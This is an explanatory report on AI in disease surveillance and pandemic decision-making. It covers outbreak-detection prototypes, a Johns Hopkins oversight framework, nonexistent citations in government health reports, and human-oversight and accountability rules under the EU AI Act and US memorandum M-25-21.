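Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have been working since early 2024 on language models that turn such reports into structured data. The centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives* describes their prototypes, which combine several models because an ensemble is more reliable than a single model. It also lists the models' weaknesses, including invented facts and slowness to incorporate new knowledge. This slowness is a particular problem for outbreak detection because the disease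 may be new.

The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) presents exploratory research in which AI helped piece together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (haokaitseng, 2026) describes BEACON, an outbreak-reporting network where AI agents draft reports and editors review each one before publication. The editors can catch false statements in a draft, but this review won't reveal outbreaks that the agents never wrote about.

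Suppose 1,000 news reports arrive in a day and 20 of them concern real outbreaks. The system flags 50, including 16 of the real ones. An analyst reads all 50 and correctly discards the 34 false alarms. Her review looks perfect, but four reports of real outbreaks are among the 950 that nobody read. If she also read 100 of those at random, she would find about 0.4 of the four on average. Daily review won't reveal how many outbreaks the system misses, so an agency needs to test it on past outbreaks.

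False alarms are also harmful when supplies are short. Antena 3 reports that in the 2026 Ebola response, analysts using AI identified possible new clusters, which allowed the authorities to send medical supplies to high-risk areas early. If a cluster turned out not to be real, protective equipment could go to one town while another ran out.

Most European countries have not automated outbreak detection. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* found such systems, which need not involve AI, in only seven of 26 countries in the EU and UK. Sweden had one in 2010 but gave it up when it changed surveillance systems.

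In *Annex 17 AI working document dos and donts*, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) tells fellows who use chatbots in their epidemiological work never to upload identifiable data, always to assess the output critically, and to use AI as a supplement to their core skills. The last rule protects future oversight, because someone who has never written an outbreak summary will struggle to judge one written by AI.

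AI may soon play a more direct part in pandemic decisions. The EU is giving the WHO more than €4 million for its intelligence work, and part of the money will support a simulator to help leaders make decisions in a pandemic. According to ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, scientists advising the Commission on AI in crises recommended human control in December 2025 and warned of AI's limits in novel or morally complex situations. Those limits matter for pandemic policy because a new pandemic is usually both novel and morally complex.

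### Six phases from Johns Hopkins

A more complete plan for supervising AI in a health emergency comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Outbreak Response Innovation, where Campbell divides the life of a system into six phases. The hypothetical influenza forecast illustrates the first five:

| Phase | What the agency does | In the hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | Decides which decision needs help and what a wrong one would cost | Officials need to know where intensive care will run short in two to four weeks |
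| 2. Build and validate | Tests the system on representative data and has independent experts review it | Data scientists test the model on past influenza seasons, by age group and region |
| 3. Integrate | Trains users and agrees how they can override the system | Forecasts appear on the emergency dashboard with a range |
| 4. Deploy | Has experts check outputs before high-stakes decisions | Epidemiologists check each forecast before it goes to the governor's office |
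| 5. Monitor and adapt | Compares predictions with events and adjusts the system | Reviewers notice within 48 hours that a new strain has made the forecasts too low |
| 6. Evaluate | Reviews what worked and whether to keep the system | No illustration |

The best parts of the plan apply outside the emergency. Campbell recommends drills, a system for reporting AI errors like the ones hospitals use for medical errors, and criteria for retiring a model that performs badly.

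A riskier suggestion is for officials to log their disagreements with the model and for developers to retrain it on that log. If an official habitually lowers forecasts because she dislikes closures, the model could learn to do the same, and she would then find little to correct in later reviews. It would be safer to retrain the model on what happened and use the log to evaluate the reviewers.

Campbell accepts that ethical guidelines and oversight bodies do not necessarily change practice, and evidence from practice is much scarcer than guidance. Harrison found eight reports among 5,400 records. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about using AI to synthesise evidence, and one about forecasting demand for health services. Most did not test effectiveness robustly. One chatbot was ineffective, and the report on it warned that it could undermine trust in the organisation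 that developed it.

The review excluded outbreaks and covered reports published up to July 2025, so it cannot show how AI performs in an epidemic or how health departments have used AI since then. Still, only two of the reports dealt with evidence synthesis, and the CDC now encourages health departments across the country to use AI agents for similar work.

### Citations of studies that do not exist

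A government health document had already contained the kind of errors the CDC's reviewers should catch. In May 2025 a presidential commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies it cited did not seem to exist. The commission's report credited one of them to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it.

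The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the footnotes contained a marker associated with OpenAI's software. The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format references, but it does not prove that ChatGPT invented the seven studies or wrote any of the report's arguments. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the health department corrected the citations and said the substance of the report was unchanged. Neither confirmed that staff had used AI.

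A false citation does not by itself prove that AI was used. In June 2025, Reuters reported that a presentation for the CDC's vaccine advisers cited a nonexistent study of a vaccine preservative. The CDC then posted a version without the citation. The scientist named in the citation had published a similar study in a different journal, with different conclusions, so a person working carelessly from memory could have made the mistake.

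The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found citations of non-existent papers in a health workforce plan that the consultancy Deloitte had prepared for the province. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, and stood by its recommendations.

Spot checks would have been a weak defence. The American report had 522 footnotes. If staff had checked 50 at random, and each of the seven false studies appeared in one footnote, the chance of missing all seven would have been about

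(472/522)⁷ ≈ 0.49

Looking up every footnote, at a minute each, would have taken one person less than nine hours, which is not long for a report meant to guide national policy.

The effect on public trust is unknown. Trust in the CDC fell over the following year, but the report wasn't a CDC document, and the changes to the agency's vaccine committee and childhood vaccine schedule came in the same period. People who heard about the false citations might have blamed the commission, the health department, AI or nobody.

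It was also hard to establish who was responsible. The Associated Press reported that Kennedy had refused to release details about who wrote the report, so outsiders could not ask the writers how the citations got there or whether anyone had checked them. The CDC later advised that a person should be accountable for the final product, but that would help only if the public, or at least an auditor, could find out who that person is.

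### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has a specific rule on human oversight, but the rule does not apply yet. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness of this bias may not be enough to prevent it.

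Organisations that use a high-risk system have duties too. Article 26 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In July 2026 the EU relaxed the act's general rule on training staff to use AI, but kept these more specific requirements (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026).

The same amendments delayed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already in use by then come under the act only if their design changes significantly. However, the 2024 text required public authorities' older systems to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changed.

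The annex does not mention epidemic forecasting. No court has yet had to interpret these high-risk rules, but the wording suggests how they would apply if an authority in the EU used tools like those of 2020 and 2021:

| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a region's hospital admissions | Not high-risk | No use on the list covers forecasts about a whole population |
| System that selects travellers for tests, like Eva | High-risk | The list includes assessing the health risk posed by a person entering the country |
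| Risk model that gives patients priority, like QCovid | Probably high-risk | The list includes evaluating people's eligibility for public healthcare services |
| Fixed formula, like those in Bavaria and at Stanford | Outside the act | People wrote all the rules, so the software infers nothing |

Eva's designers could argue that it estimated prevalence in groups of travellers and never assessed individuals. A court might not accept this argument, because a traveller's group determined their chance of being tested.

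These categories could give a traveller swabbed at an airport more legal protection than people in a region where a forecast helps close every school. This makes some sense, because the high-risk rules mainly protect individuals from decisions about them, and voters can remove a minister who misuses a forecast. The exclusion of fixed formulas is harder to defend. The act would not cover the two formulas that left high-risk people waiting for a vaccine, although other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, could still apply.

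The act also has an emergency exception. Under Article 46, a national regulator can allow a high-risk system into use for a limited period before its formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting people's lives and health. The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the main requirements, including human oversight. If there is an imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request permission without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results. Discarding a forecast nobody had acted on would be easy, but it would be much harder to discard the results of border tests that had already led the government to restrict travel from a country.

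Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated a text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A European health authority can therefore publish reviewed AI-written advice without a label, while the CDC's guidance favours disclosure for anything the public will see. The exemption sets no minimum time for the review, so a hurried one might be enough to qualify.

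### The American memorandum and its waivers

US federal agencies follow a memorandum called M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The CDC lists it among the directives behind its strategy. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. For such a system, an agency must:

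- test it before use and assess its likely impact
- monitor it and train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal
- seek feedback from users and the public

The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. An agency could argue that the strict rules do not apply to a bed forecast because it is only one of several things its officials consider. If those officials relied heavily on the forecast, they would then have fewer safeguards than they need. An audit of how often they departed from the forecast would be better evidence of its role than the agency's description.

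An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must track its waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget.

Both grounds would be easy to claim in an epidemic. If testing a forecast takes three weeks and hospitals will be full in two, a waiver may well be right. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which is a reason for somebody else to check the decision. An agency could limit the damage by putting an end date on each waiver and doing the omitted tests while the system is in use.

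The memorandum does not bind state or local health departments, which make many of the decisions in an epidemic. Campbell reports that at least 30 states have issued guidance on AI for their agencies. Maryland law requires its agencies to list and assess their high-risk systems. An executive order of December 2025 could weaken such laws, because it authorises the federal government to challenge state rules that conflict with national AI policy and to withhold some funding. A county that buys a forecasting system may then have little to guide it besides the CDC's non-binding advice.

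### Following or overriding a recommendation

An official who acts on an AI system's recommendation is still responsible for the decision. Campbell's framework leaves ultimate accountability with elected officials and public health leaders, and neither the AI Act nor the memorandum transfers it to software. The practical effect depends on whether people want to remove the official, cancel the decision or receive compensation.

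Voters can remove a governor for a decision only if they know what the governor decided. "The model recommended it" could hide a political choice, just as "following the science" did in Britain. An official who overrides a forecast should also explain why. If she delays closing schools because she thinks the forecast is too high, she should say so and give her own estimate. If she accepts the forecast but considers schooling more important, she should say that, so voters can judge her reason.

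In the United States, a court can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency failed to connect the evidence to its choice. An agency would have trouble meeting this test if it cited an AI output it could not explain, and could also have trouble if it rejected a forecast without recording why.

European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vaccine ranking might count as automated even if a clerk approves every entry, because the clerk adds nothing to the result.

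Compensation is usually the hardest to get. The US federal government is generally immune from claims over policy judgements that the law left to its officials, even if they abused their discretion. A restaurant owner could therefore prove that a forecast was careless and still receive nothing. In the EU, a new directive extends the rules on defective products to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. People could claim against the maker of a defective AI system, but only for harms such as injury and damaged property, so the directive wouldn't help the restaurant owner either.

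Blame inside an agency may affect reviewers more than any of these laws. Suppose a reviewer must either follow a recommendation or override it, and exactly one of these is right. Let q be the probability that the system is wrong, F the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation, and V the blame for overriding a right one. She minimises her expected blame by overriding only when

q > V/(V + F)

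If wrongly following the system and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, a staff member who wants to minimise blame will override it whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame, she will override only when she is more than 75% sure the system is wrong. This imbalance is plausible even in an agency that encourages staff to use their judgement, because someone who follows the official system can say that she followed procedure, whereas an override is her own decision.

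An agency can reduce the imbalance by investigating reviewers' wrong approvals as seriously as their wrong overrides. It should also ask who chose the system and who set the conditions for the review. A reviewer who had every chance to ring the hospitals but didn't should answer for that. If a reviewer had only ten minutes and no data beyond the system's own, the managers who designed the job bear most of the responsibility.
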